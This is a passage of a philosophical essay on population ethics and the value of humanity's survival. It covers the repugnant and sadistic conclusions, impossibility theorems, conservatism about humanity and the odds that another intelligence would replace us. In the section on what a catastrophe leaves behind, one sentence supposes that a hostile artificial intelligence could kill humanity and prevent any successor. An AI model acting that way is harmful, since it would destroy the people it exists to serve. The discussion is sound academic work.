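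Animals and short-lived minds are difficult for this view too. Most animals' lives, even if worth living, probably fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Mogensen points out that the world would then be better without almost all animals. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson suggested a lower critical level for species whose members have less unified lives, and a level of zero for those that live only in the present. But if the level for ants is zero, enough ants with lives barely worth living would be better than any human utopia.

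Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by copies of scanned human brains, many of which do a single task and exist for only minutes or hours. On the total view, this future could be wonderful if those brief lives went well, but it would be a catastrophe on a critical-level view that sets a high level for every kind of mind.

The average view also leads to the sadistic conclusion. If the first 100 people average 7, adding 1,000 people at 5 lowers the average to 5.2, while adding one tormented person at −5 lowers it only to 6.9. If a large background population averages zero, the average view instead leads to something like the repugnant conclusion, because adding enough barely good lives is then better than adding fewer excellent ones. Variable-value views have both problems too. Tarsney and Thomas find these results nearly as counterintuitive as the originals. In one respect, the results make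 average and variable-value views worse than a total or critical-level view, which has only one of the two problems.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Arrhenius (2000) proved in *An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies* that any axiology that is based only on welfare and meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counter-intuitive conclusions. Somebody may still find a better formula, but the theorem limits what a formula of this kind can achieve.

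Many such proofs assume that a good axiology must avoid the repugnant conclusion, and some philosophers reply that we should simply accept it. Arrhenius therefore replaced that assumption with a weaker one in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011). Put informally, the five conditions in the later proof are:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
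- A slight gain for one person does not outweigh a fall from very high to very low welfare for a large enough number of others.
- It is not worse to take a little from one well-off person if this brings enough worse-off people up to the level that person is left with.
- Some number of miserable lives is bad enough that adding them is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living, however many people that is.
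- Adding some population of excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

The first condition is very hard to reject. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* weakens it further, so that it covers only cases like 1,000 people at welfare level 6 compared with 1,000 people at level 5. Yet no axiology can satisfy all five conditions. The total view violates the fifth, because enough barely good lives can make up for any number of terrible ones. The average view and views with a positive critical level violate the fourth.

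The theorem shows that if its background assumptions are true, at least one of these attractive claims is false. It does not show which one is false, or that we can never compare two populations. For example, the total view and every view with a positive critical level imply that a future of nothing but torment would be worse than extinction.

One background assumption is that we can get from an excellent life to a terrible one in a finite number of slight steps. The lexical total view denies this. It holds that at some point the next step down removes a deep good, which is not a slight loss. Anyone who doubts that such a point exists will not find this response very attractive.

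There may be other ways to resolve particular conflicts. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) aims to avoid both conclusions while keeping the standard axioms of population economics. But it proves that a stronger ban on sadistic results, together with three other conditions, implies a weak repugnant conclusion, in which a huge population with wellbeing just above a critical level is better than a smaller, happier one. This conclusion may not be very repugnant if the critical level is high enough.

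### If suffering counts for more than happiness

So far, a unit of suffering has counted as much as a unit of happiness. Suppose that of the 1,000 future people, 900 have a welfare of 6 and 100 have a welfare of −4. The total is still 5,000. If negative welfare counts ten times as much, the weighted total falls to 1,400. If it counts fourteen times as much, the total is −200 and extinction is better.

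Under *prioritarianism*, the view that benefits matter more the worse off someone is, a life at −5 makes the world worse by more than a life at 5 makes it better. Mogensen therefore concludes that prioritarians should be more pessimistic about the future than supporters of the total view. We could also build this asymmetry into the measure of each person's welfare, by counting a pain as lowering it more than an equally intense and lasting pleasure raises it. The total view would still add up everyone's welfare, but many lives would be assigned a lower number.

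Mogensen (2022) examines a much stronger claim, that no amount of happiness can make up for even one life of extreme suffering. The argument starts with two premises that many people accept. It can be illustrated with a life spent in a stupor, in which the only good or bad feeling is a slightly irritating buzz.

- Ten billion long lives of unbroken agony are worse than any number of buzzing lives.
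- However many happy people we add to the world, the addition makes things worse if enough buzzing lives come with them.

The first premise implies that one life of agony is worse than any number of buzzing lives. If one life of agony were no worse than a million buzzing lives, then ten billion lives of agony would be no worse than ten billion times a million buzzing lives, which contradicts the premise. The same reasoning works for any other number. By the second premise, enough buzzing lives outweigh any amount of happiness, so one life of agony does too. If even one such life lies ahead, it would be better if there were no more lives at all.

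Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion. One way to avoid it is to define agony as a level of wellbeing so low that we can be fairly confident nobody will ever live such a life. Another is to deny that we can always compare two populations, but this helps less than it seems to, because it would still follow that no amount of happiness makes up for some fixed number of agonised lives, perhaps ten billion. If we expect 10²⁸ future people, each person's chance of such a life must be below one in 10¹⁸ to keep the expected number below ten billion.

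Supporters of the total view can reject the first premise. On their view, enough buzzing lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. Philosophers call this the *reverse repugnant conclusion* and usually treat it as an objection to the total view, but Mogensen suggests that it may be worth accepting if the alternative is to welcome the end of all sentient life.

On the lexical total view, the second premise is false instead. Some human lives could be so good that no number of slightly bad lives outweighs them. This would matter greatly if our survival brings billions of farmed animals into existence and their lives are only slightly bad. Mogensen told 80,000 Hours that farmed shrimp might have such lives, since they may be barely conscious, but warned that we should be suspicious of an idea so convenient for us. He still suspects that human extinction would be very bad. We might yet end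 the worst treatment of farmed animals, and an asteroid large enough to kill us all would also kill many wild animals.

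## Reasons for survival beyond the welfare of future lives

Someone could reject every formula for adding up welfare and still want humanity to continue. According to an abstract posted by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton points out that a dystopia could contain more happiness on balance than a utopia. Yet extinction would seem terrible if it prevented the utopia but not if it prevented the dystopia. If so, how bad extinction would be depends on more than the total happiness it would prevent.

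Philosophers have suggested several things that could make human survival matter beyond the welfare of future lives. For each, we can ask whether a successor would preserve it or it would end with us.

### Work that later people will carry on

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks us to imagine that we will each live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our own death. The title refers to the lives of other people after we die. Scheffler thinks most of us would be dismayed by the news. Few of us would be indifferent because we won't be there to see it, so we must care about more than our own experiences. Nor would many of us decide whether to be sorry by adding up all the joys and torments the asteroid would end.

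Part of the explanation lies in what it means to value something. Scheffler holds that valuing something takes more than believing it is valuable. It normally includes certain feelings about the thing and seeing reasons to act for its sake, and it comes very close to wanting the thing to last. If a man said he valued his village choir but didn't care whether it disbanded next week, we would wonder what he meant.

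The news would also change what seemed worth doing in the meantime. Scheffler's main example is cancer research. A cure may be generations away, and even a cure found tomorrow would help patients only for a short time. Much the same is true of building bridges, reforming institutions and protecting the environment. Scheffler is less sure about novels and music, which would still have an audience for a while.

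The asteroid also kills everyone we love, which makes it hard to tell how much of our dismay is about humanity's extinction. Scheffler therefore uses a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people become infertile but nobody dies early. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's summary, people in the novel lose interest even in food, sex, art and nature. Scheffler conjectures that we too would lose interest in many of our activities.

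The philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, doubted that the damage would be so widespread. A good meal or an evening of music with friends doesn't seem to depend on there being later generations, and a novel is weak evidence of how real people would react. But even if they are right about meals and music, the cancer laboratory is still an example of the damage.

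In *A good exit*, Handfield turns the idea into a simple model. Each generation's wellbeing is the sum of its *private goods*, which it produces and enjoys itself, and its *shared goods*, which it gets when later generations carry on its projects. Suppose our private goods are worth 6 and our descendants' efforts would add 3. Our wellbeing is then 9 if our descendants exist and 6 if they don't.

Every species dies out eventually, so some generation has to be the last. The philosopher James Lenman concluded that, from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no obvious difference when this happens. Handfield replies that postponing extinction always benefits the generation that would otherwise have been last. The generation that becomes last instead cannot say that we made it worse off, because of the non-identity problem. On this account, the strongest reasons to prolong our species belong to the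 people living near its end, who may not include us.

Handfield thinks these shared goods depend on cultural continuity, not biological species. If unrelated aliens happened to produce the achievements we hope for from our descendants, our lives would go no better. By that standard, machines that grew up with our science and music could continue much of our work. The raccoon civilisation could do so only if it found our libraries and learned from them. Some projects would end with us in any case. A machine could finish a human mathematician's proof, but the search for a cure for cancer would have no purpose if nobody were left who could get the disease.

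### Keeping what is already valuable

*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Suppose a museum can make a slightly finer statue, but only by destroying a fine one. In Cohen's view, a museum that does this happily treats the old statue as a mere container for beauty. We can value something as the particular valuable thing it is, or for its special relation to us. A stranger may want an old oak kept because it is a magnificent tree, while a widow may want it kept because her husband proposed under it.

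Frick takes a similar view of humanity in *On the survival of humanity*. He argues that it has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He points to our capacities for language and rational thought, our sensitivity to moral reasons, our art and science, and our sense of history. He argues that the right response to something with this kind of value includes wanting it to survive, but not wanting as many examples of it as possible. This fits the feelings of many people, who want humanity to last but don't want the largest population the Earth can hold. Frick leaves open how strong our reason to preserve humanity is, and exactly what it is a reason to do.

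Finneron-Burns thinks this argument switches between the value of humans and the value of humanity. We can respect the Great Sphinx of Giza without wanting more Sphinxes, but humans die. If respecting the value of *humans* gives us no reason to make more of them, it allows extinction, a conclusion Frick told her he did not intend. If the value belongs to *humanity*, he has to explain what humanity is, apart from the people who make it up. She suggests that humanity is more like a forest than the Sphinx, because a forest lasts only if somebody plants new trees. This comparison seems to help Frick, since a forester can plant trees to make the forest last without wanting as many trees as possible. People can also conserve a forest even though it is unclear how few trees still make one.

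Handfield doubts that it is good in itself for a species to last longer. Handfield compares two possible human histories, one with as many people alive at a time as New York has, and the other with only as many as Swindon, an English town. The Swindon-sized history lasts long enough for the same total number of people to live, and each life in one history is matched by an equally good life in the other. Handfield sees no reason to prefer either. Anyone who shares Frick's attitude will probably prefer the longer one, and it is hard to think of a further argument that would settle the disagreement.

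Nebel raises a more general doubt in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021). Even if we should value things for themselves, it does not follow that we should refuse to replace them. Suppose you own a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, and you lose it while acquiring another of hers that is just as valuable. You may have little to regret, even though you did not value the first dress merely as a means to something else. We also have no reason to preserve a chalk drawing on a pavement for ever. Frick accepts a limit of this kind. He thinks we should savour a concert and cherish a painting, and he groups species with paintings because they can survive for a long time if cared for.

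Nebel prefers a conservatism that protects valuable beings *for whom* things can be good or bad. This view would count against replacing a person with someone slightly happier. It would protect humanity as a whole only if things can be good or bad for humanity itself, apart from its members.

Cohen's conservatism implies that no successors, however splendid, would make up for the loss of humanity, because it opposes this kind of replacement. Frick's answer is harder to work out. Machines could have every capacity on his list and still might not replace humanity, just as a perfect copy of a statue has all the beauty of the original but does not bring it back. Frick also thinks, however, that much of what we mean by humanity would be lost if each human generation knew nothing of those before it. If our links to the past matter that much, a successor that inherited them might preserve part of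 humanity's value. Mogensen imagines a far future with no human bodies but billions of scanned minds, each with a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. Many people would find that very different from extinction.

### Beings capable of responsibility

Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that our first duty is to ensure that humanity continues to exist. As far as we know, only humans can take responsibility for what they do. Without such beings there would be no responsibility, so Jonas thought that every other responsibility presupposes this one. He held that we owe this duty to the "idea of Man" rather than to future people, who have no right to be born. This makes it more like an impersonal reason than a directed duty, but Jonas thought it unconditional, so humanity would have no right to end itself even if everyone alive freely agreed to have no children.

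One difficulty is that once the last responsible person died, no responsibility would go unmet, because nobody would have any. Jonas's answer relied on a philosophy of nature in which having purposes is good in itself and human beings have them in the highest form. Readers who don't share that view may find responsibility admirable without agreeing that the world must contain it.

Ord's argument about moral agents starts from a similar point. Finneron-Burns reports him as writing that humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and that if we fail, the capacity to push the world towards what is best or just will vanish. Unlike Jonas's duty, this argument is much weaker if a civilisation around another star also cares about justice.

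Our being the only moral agents could matter in two ways. It might make us more precious, as the last copy of a book is more precious than one of a thousand, though we don't usually think a person's importance depends on how many others there are. It could also matter because wild animals will go on suffering after we are gone, and nobody else on Earth could decide to help them. The strength of this second reason depends on how we act, and our treatment of farmed animals counts against it.

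Ord counts any new moral agents we give rise to as part of humanity, so artificial minds could preserve what he values if they really responded to moral reasons. A new species could bring back moral agency after a gap of fifty million years. Jonas wrote about human beings, but the argument from responsibility seems to apply to any being capable of it.

### Unfinished business

People also say that humanity should survive to finish what it has started. Bruce Tonn calls this *unfinished business*. According to Finneron-Burns, Tonn thinks we should prevent extinction to preserve what humans have made and let them keep creating and improving things. Parfit described people with a related view, who care most about the highest achievements in science, art and moral progress and expect these to come in future centuries.

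Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that we also owe something to past people who made grave sacrifices for later generations, and that we would wrong them by letting those sacrifices come to nothing. This is a directed duty owed to people who certainly existed, but its scope is uncertain. If a woman died in 1943 hiding her neighbours' children, and the children lived to be old, extinction in 2200 would not make her sacrifice pointless. The argument works better for someone who gave up a great deal specifically for the distant future.

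History also may not have a shape that extinction could spoil. When a girl dies at ten, we know roughly what she missed, because human lives have a usual course. Lenman argues that species have no such course. Whether today belongs to humanity's childhood or its old age depends on how long humanity lasts. Handfield adds that we should value achievements, not the mere fact that they keep increasing. Few people would give up a substantial part of what science has discovered to make the period of discovery last longer.

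Specific unfinished tasks are easier to defend as reasons for survival than the human story as a whole. A people that has promised to return stolen land has something to finish, however history as a whole unfolds. Whether a successor could finish it for them depends on the task. Anyone might complete the periodic table, but new owners of the land could not apologise for us unless they were in some sense our heirs.

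The next table compares machines that inherit our culture with a new species that evolves long afterwards and knows nothing of us. It assumes that both live well.

| Reason for survival | Machines that inherit our culture | A new species with no link to us |
|---|---|---|
| Present projects need later people | Preserve much of the value | Does not preserve it |
| Existing valuable things should last (Cohen) | Do not preserve it | Does not preserve it |
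| Humanity has final value (Frick) | May preserve part of it | Does not preserve it |
| Responsible beings should exist (Jonas) | Preserve it, if they can be responsible and need not be human | Same condition, after a gap |
| We may be the only moral agents (Ord) | Preserve it, if they respond to moral reasons | Restores it after a gap |
| Unfinished business | Preserve some of it | Preserves little of it |

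Finneron-Burns places less value on machine successors than most others in this table. Because she counts human bodies as part of humanity, she concludes that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. The kinship we feel with other humans may give us a reason to prefer human survival to replacement, but it does not show that a world of flourishing machines would be no better than an empty one. A mother can hope that her own children inherit the farm and still prefer that strangers run it than that it be abandoned.

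### How much could these values add?

We have to weigh all these values against the welfare of the people who would live. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that there is no principled way to do this. Fanciullo's targets include Frick, Kaczmarek and Beard, and Scheffler, who argued in a 2018 book that humanity's own value gives us reason to extend the chain of generations under conditions in which people can flourish.

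None of these philosophers wants humanity to continue no matter what. They accept that extinction would be better if everyone born from now on would be miserable, with no chance of improvement. Fanciullo assumes they would say the same if every future life were just barely not worth living, though they would presumably want humanity to survive if every future life were just barely worth living. Fanciullo then moves from one of these two futures to the other by changing one life at a time.

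Suppose there are 1,000 future lives, each with a welfare of either 1 or −1, that survival itself is worth 100, and that extinction is worth zero.

| Lives at 1 | Lives at −1 | Total welfare | Total with 100 added for survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | 98 |
| 450 | 550 | −100 | 0 |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −900 |

In the third row, welfare is barely negative. If survival is not better than extinction there, humanity's own value can be worth at most 2, the difference between one slightly good life and one slightly bad one. That is very little for something as important as final value is supposed to be. If survival is still better in the third row, it must stop being better somewhere further down. If humanity's own value is 100, this happens at 450 good lives, and if it is 200, at 400. Fanciullo sees no reason to choose one number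 over another.

Defenders could say that survival and extinction are incommensurate when welfare is slightly negative, as nursing and pottery were for the young man choosing a career. But survival must still become *worse* than extinction somewhere before the last row, and we can again ask where. That might happen only when the last good life turns bad, but it is hard to believe that one slightly good life among 999 slightly bad ones could make that difference.

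Fanciullo admits that this does not prove the views false. There may be a correct cut-off that we cannot identify. The objection also applies to much of ordinary life. A town council that pays to keep a medieval chapel standing cannot say exactly how many hospital beds the chapel is worth, but it may still be right that the chapel is worth something and less than a thousand beds.

Fanciullo prefers to count welfare alone because the verdicts are then straightforward. That holds in the table, where the numbers are given. In practice, we would first have to decide what level of welfare counts as zero and how many pleasant years make up for one year of agony, and those answers may look just as arbitrary.

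Fanciullo's later paper, *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), accepts that many *conditional* views escape the attack but argues that they face a further challenge. On these views, humanity has its added value only if some condition holds, for example that total welfare is not negative. That value could be enormous whenever people live well enough, and could justify great efforts to prevent extinction, yet be zero in the third row. This suits Frick, who wants humanity to flourish and not merely survive. But if the condition is a sharp threshold, a drop in one life's welfare from 1 to −1 could eliminate a value of a million. If the value fades gradually instead, defenders of the view must say how quickly, and the problem of arbitrariness returns.

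Our descendants could actually face a conflict of this kind. In about five billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant, and the Earth will be too hot to live on long before then. Even if people escape to other stars, those will burn out too. Handfield therefore expects that, if our species lasts long enough, it will reach a point after which every life is wretched. The people alive shortly before that point would have strong reasons of their own to have children, who would carry on everything they cared about, even though it would be better from an impartial standpoint if they didn't.

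### Whether humanity is worth conserving

Mogensen doubts that conservatism supports survival as strongly as Frick suggests, even apart from the worry that greedily neutral lives could cancel out whatever value it adds. Suppose the total view implies that survival would be slightly worse than extinction. A bias towards keeping valuable things might not tip the balance towards survival, Mogensen argues, because Cohen wanted to keep things that are valuable on the whole, and did not defend unjust institutions merely because there was something good about them. If our future contains so much suffering that the total view favours extinction, this is strong evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole.

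A defender of humanity's value beyond welfare could reply that a thing can be valuable even when keeping it would cause too much suffering. If we could save a Vermeer only by making its guards miserable, we should let it go, but it would still be a great painting. This reply is plausible when the suffering comes from something like a hotter Sun, but much less so when humans inflict it, because cruelty reflects badly on the species.

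The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended, because the species had lost its worthy status. Mogensen takes this to mean that humanity no longer deserves the kind of care we give to the Grand Canyon. One might object that the victims and their rescuers belonged to the species too, and that Nozick judges all of humanity by what the murderers did.

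Humans have also been very bad for other species, which conservatives want to keep too. Mogensen cites evidence that mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have been going extinct over the last 500 years at least as fast as in the five great mass extinctions, and that total losses could be comparable within three centuries. New species may eventually replace them, as happened after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, but a conservative wants to keep the species that exist now. Writers on artificial intelligence warn that machines might one day threaten us as we now threaten other species. If that is a reason to protect humanity from machines, the same reason applies to protecting other species from us. A conservative can want to keep humanity and every other species, but conservatism alone is not enough to decide what to give up when we cannot keep them all.

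## Whether another intelligence would take our place

Parfit thought that killing the last 80 million people would make more difference than killing everyone else. This view depends on the assumption that nothing would take our place. If a raccoon civilisation were certain to arise and to live as well as our descendants would have, someone who values good lives wherever they occur would think the deaths of the last 80 million people little worse than the deaths of any other 80 million.

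### How much a replacement would save

A simple formula, offered only as an illustration, shows what the loss from our extinction depends on:

loss = V × (1 − q × s × r)

V is the value our future would have had, and q is the chance that another intelligence replaces us. If one does, it would use a share s of the planets, energy and materials that our descendants would have used. r is the value it would create with each unit of those resources, relative to what we would have created.

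| Chance of replacement (q) | Share of resources (s) | Relative value (r) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 64% of V |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 10% of V |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.5 | 145% of V |

In the last row, the newcomers do more harm than good, so our extinction costs more than the whole value of our own future.

The formula assumes that value is additive, so a good life on another planet can make up for one that is missing here. This fits the total view and critical-level views, but not Cohen's conservatism, on which no replacement makes up for losing humanity. The formula also leaves out the deaths of the people alive at the time, which no later civilisation can undo.

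Even a 90 per cent chance that another intelligence would perfectly replace us leaves a great deal at stake in human extinction. If Sagan was right that 500 trillion people are still to come, a 10 per cent chance of losing them without a perfect replacement is an expected loss of 50 trillion lives.

Whether another intelligence would replace us also affects which gambles look worthwhile. Suppose a government can choose a safe course worth 100, or a risky one with an even chance of producing a future worth 180 or killing everyone. If nothing would replace us, the risky course is worth 90 on average, so the safe one is better. If a civilisation worth 60 would follow our extinction, the risky course is worth 120 on average. An impartial observer who only added up value would then take the gamble. The eight billion people who might die would still have good reason to object.

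### How improbable were we?

The chance that a new intelligent species would evolve on Earth depends partly on how lucky we were to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that we were very lucky. As Mills and colleagues explain, his argument starts from the coincidence that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life, when the Earth was about five billion years old. Evolution and the burning of stars seem unrelated, so the time that intelligence typically takes to evolve could be much shorter than the Sun's life, about the same, or much longer.

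Carter compared the time intelligence typically takes to evolve with the lifetime of a star. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, he reasoned, we should have appeared when Earth was much younger. If the two times were about the same, that would be an implausible coincidence. He therefore favored the remaining option, that intelligence typically takes much longer. In that case, most planets never produce it before their stars die, and the few that do usually produce it late. This implies that beings like us are rare.

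He explained the long delay by suggesting that evolution had to pass one or more *hard steps*, each of which takes much longer on average than the time a planet has available. Similarly, if burglars have four hours to open three safes that each usually take years, nearly all of them will fail. Among the few who succeed, each safe takes about an hour on average, with about an hour left over, even if one safe is much harder than the others. With n hard steps, the chance of success is proportional to the available time raised to the power n. If there are six steps, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance.

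The history of life seems to fit this pattern. Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, whereas image-forming eyes evolved perhaps forty times. The gaps between the five average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest.

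Mills and colleagues offer another explanation for both patterns, though they do not claim to have refuted the model. An event can look unique without being improbable. Its first occurrence may have prevented others by filling the niche or changing the environment, as our ancestors may have done to their rivals. Or it may have happened several times and left only one set of survivors. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired the machinery for photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago, until they recognised that an amoeba had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of that amoeba are known, compared with more than half a million species of land plants. If it had evolved and died out a billion years earlier, we would almost certainly not know about it.

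Our late arrival may also have a simpler cause. People cannot live permanently in air with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88 per cent. Oxygen did not settle near its present level until 420 to 400 million years ago, about nine-tenths of the way through the Earth's history. If Mills and colleagues are right, we arrived late because the Earth could not support us earlier, and intelligence may evolve fairly reliably once a planet has suitable conditions.

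### Could it happen again on Earth?

Bacteria, plants and animals would probably survive most of the disasters that could cause human extinction, so evolution would not have to start from scratch. Whether another intelligence would take our place on Earth therefore depends on how hard it is for animals like raccoons to evolve into city-builders. That step could be easy even if the origin of life was so unlikely that we are alone in the galaxy.

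Suppose human-like intelligence has the same chance of evolving each year, given animals like those alive now. If it takes ten billion years on average, the chance that it evolves in the next billion years is about 10 per cent. If it takes 100 million years on average, it is almost certain to evolve in the next billion.

Our own case does little to settle which figure is closer to the truth. People could have breathed the air for about the last 400 million years, and we know of one civilisation that has appeared in that time. At that rate, the chance of another in the next billion years would be 92 per cent. But the question can only be asked on a planet where intelligence has evolved, so we were bound to find at least one success, however unlikely it was. We might also have missed an earlier civilisation, since Mills and colleagues think the traces of an industrial one from hundreds of millions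 of years ago could be absent or hard to recognise.

Other animals provide better evidence. Crows and octopuses both use tools, though our last common ancestor with octopuses was probably a tiny marine worm. Mills and colleagues conclude that nearly every ability behind our technology exists in some form in other lineages. Evolution can also repeat itself. According to Big Think, sea turtles evolved the traits for eating seagrass several times, as changes in climate and habitat drove earlier seagrass eaters extinct and later made the same way of life possible again. But those turtles started with similar bodies and faced similar conditions. Many animals have evolved some intelligence, but so far only our lineage has developed writing and engines. Confidence in any figure for q, high or low, is hard to justify.

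A new species would also have to survive its own inventions. Tonn (2007), in *Futures Sustainability*, compares the chance that humans avoid extinction with the chance that new intelligent life evolves, multiplied by the chance that it then avoids extinction. Our extinction would improve the prospects of life from Earth only if the product were larger. If humans have a 50 per cent chance of lasting, and a new species has a 60 per cent chance of evolving and would be as good at surviving as we are, the product is 30 per cent, which is lower than our 50 per cent. Since the product can never be larger than the new species' chance of survival, our extinction could help only if that species were more likely to survive than we are.

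If anything, the comparison is biased against humans, because a new species may still evolve if we try to last and fail. With the same numbers, life from Earth would have a 65 per cent chance of lasting if we tried first and a 30 per cent chance if we disappeared now. This assumes that our failure would not ruin the planet or use up too much of the time left.

### What the catastrophe leaves behind

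The chance that another intelligent species would take our place depends partly on how we die out. If an engineered virus killed every human but could not infect other species, chimpanzees would survive, and our common ancestor with them lived only some millions of years ago. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs would kill nearly all land animals heavier than about 25 kilograms, leaving much less for a successor to evolve from. After the earlier impact, humans took 66 million years to evolve from the small mammals that survived.

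A delay of that length might not matter much if the Earth remains habitable for another billion years. A lower chance of recovery would matter more. If q is 0.6 after the virus and 0.2 after the asteroid, and the new species would do as well as us with the same resources, the expected loss is 40 per cent of V from the virus and 80 per cent from the asteroid. Someone who could remove a one-in-a-million risk of either should then care twice as much about removing the asteroid risk.

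In practice, the two disasters may differ even more. Humans are hard to wipe out because even a small fraction of us would have food stores and a knowledge of farming, which no other large animal has. An asteroid big enough to kill all of us would probably kill almost every other large animal too. A disease is unusual because it can destroy one species and spare the rest. At the other extreme, a hostile artificial intelligence could kill us and stop anything else from evolving.

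### Civilisations around other stars

If nothing on Earth replaced us, a civilisation from elsewhere might. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to estimate how common such civilisations are without having seen any. They begin by asking why we appeared so early. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but the smallest stars can shine for about 20 trillion years. If life has to pass six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable 100 times as long as another has a trillion times the chance of producing a civilisation. Nearly all civilisations should therefore appear around long-lived stars in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

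"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that we are here so early because there is a deadline for civilisations like ours to appear. Some civilisations, which the paper calls *grabby*, spread quickly, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent new civilisations like ours from arising there. Once they have filled the universe, nobody can appear in an empty region, so beings who see an empty sky must have arrived early.

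The model has three parameters:

- **How often grabby civilisations arise.** Hanson and colleagues assume that our date is typical of the dates at which such civilisations begin. This does not require that we become grabby. Someone on a strange planet can estimate its gravity from how high they think they could jump, without jumping.
- **How fast they spread.** We see no regions that aliens have changed. If aliens spread slowly, we would probably see some. If they spread at nearly the speed of light, we would not see them until shortly before they arrived. For example, ignoring the expansion of the universe, settlers travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light from a billion light-years away would arrive only about 110 million years after the first light from their home.
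- **How steeply the chance of a civilisation rises with time.** This depends on the number of hard steps, which they estimate from the Earth's history. As with the burglars, a 5.4-billion-year window with n hard steps should divide into n + 1 roughly equal gaps. The 1.1 billion years that remain for complex life suggest about four steps, while the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear suggest about twelve. After some corrections, they use a power of 6 as a middle estimate and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

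With these inputs, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. If this is right, our extinction would leave very little of our part of the universe permanently empty. Other civilisations would arrive later than we would have, after many stars had burned out, but s could still be high. By the same reasoning, somebody else would otherwise have settled most of the territory our descendants would gain by spreading across space, which raises the separate question of whether taking it would be wrong.

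According to the model, even if quiet civilisations last a million years on average, we should expect another to have existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 civilisations ever becomes grabby. So if we have or had quiet neighbours, our own chance of a vast future is probably small, and V in the formula would be much lower than people usually assume.

All of this rests on very little evidence, mainly the date when we appeared and the lack of any visible sign of other civilisations. Mills and colleagues question the starting assumption that there were hard steps. Without them, the chance of a civilisation need not rise so steeply with time. Hanson and colleagues can accommodate some of this criticism, since their model allows for long delays such as the wait for oxygen. But delays leave less time for hard steps, which lowers the estimated number of them. If delays explain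 most of our history, we may not be surprisingly early.

We would also be less early if planets around small stars are usually uninhabitable, perhaps because of violent flares or because one side always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path like ours. Ocean worlds, for instance, might avoid many of these problems. It is hard to say how strong that reply is, because we know of life only on Earth.

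The apparent silence of the sky is weaker evidence about quiet civilisations than about loud ones. Mills and colleagues report that most people who search for alien signals are not puzzled by the silence, because they have examined so little of what there is to search. *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, a 2025 essay, notes that estimates of how often spacefaring civilisations arise can be uncertain by 40 to 100 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). With uncertainty that large, we should take seriously both a crowded universe and one in which we are alone.

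### Would others do better or worse than us?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that if other civilisations settled the space we leave, they would probably do worse with it than our descendants would, judged by the values we would hold after careful reflection. Those values probably depend partly on human culture and brain structure, so we should expect to share more of them with future humans than with intelligent ants.

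Their argument has its most surprising effect on people who are pessimistic about humanity. In the table below, each future contains 100 units of good and bad combined, and the others' ratio of good to bad is half ours. The last column shows the value of our future minus the expected value of a 50 per cent chance of theirs.

| Our future | Our net value | The others' net value | Value of our survival |
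|---|---|---|---|
| 80 good, 20 bad | 60 | 33 | 43 |
| 60 good, 40 bad | 20 | −14 | 27 |
| 40 good, 60 bad | −20 | −50 | 5 |

If others would replace us, the person in the top row should care somewhat less about preventing our extinction, because the others would also do some good. In the middle row, the others would do more harm than good, which makes our survival more valuable. Even the pessimist in the bottom row, who would prefer an empty universe to one full of our descendants, should want us to survive, because somebody else's descendants might otherwise fill the universe, and that would be worse still.

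This result depends heavily on the numbers. If our future would be bad, our survival is an improvement only if the replacement's future would be more than 1 ÷ q times as bad. In the table, q is 0.5, so the replacement's future must be more than twice as bad as ours, and it is 2.5 times as bad. If q were 0.1, it would have to be more than ten times as bad.

The others might also create less good and less bad than we would. They would probably start millions or billions of years after us and reach fewer galaxies. And if they cared mainly about things that mean nothing to us, such as arranging rocks, they might create little happiness and little misery. Brauner and Grosse-Holz include this possibility in their calculations. If the others created only a fifth as much good and bad as we would, with the same poor ratio, their net value in the bottom row would be −10. Our survival would then be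 worth −15, so the pessimist would again count it as bad.

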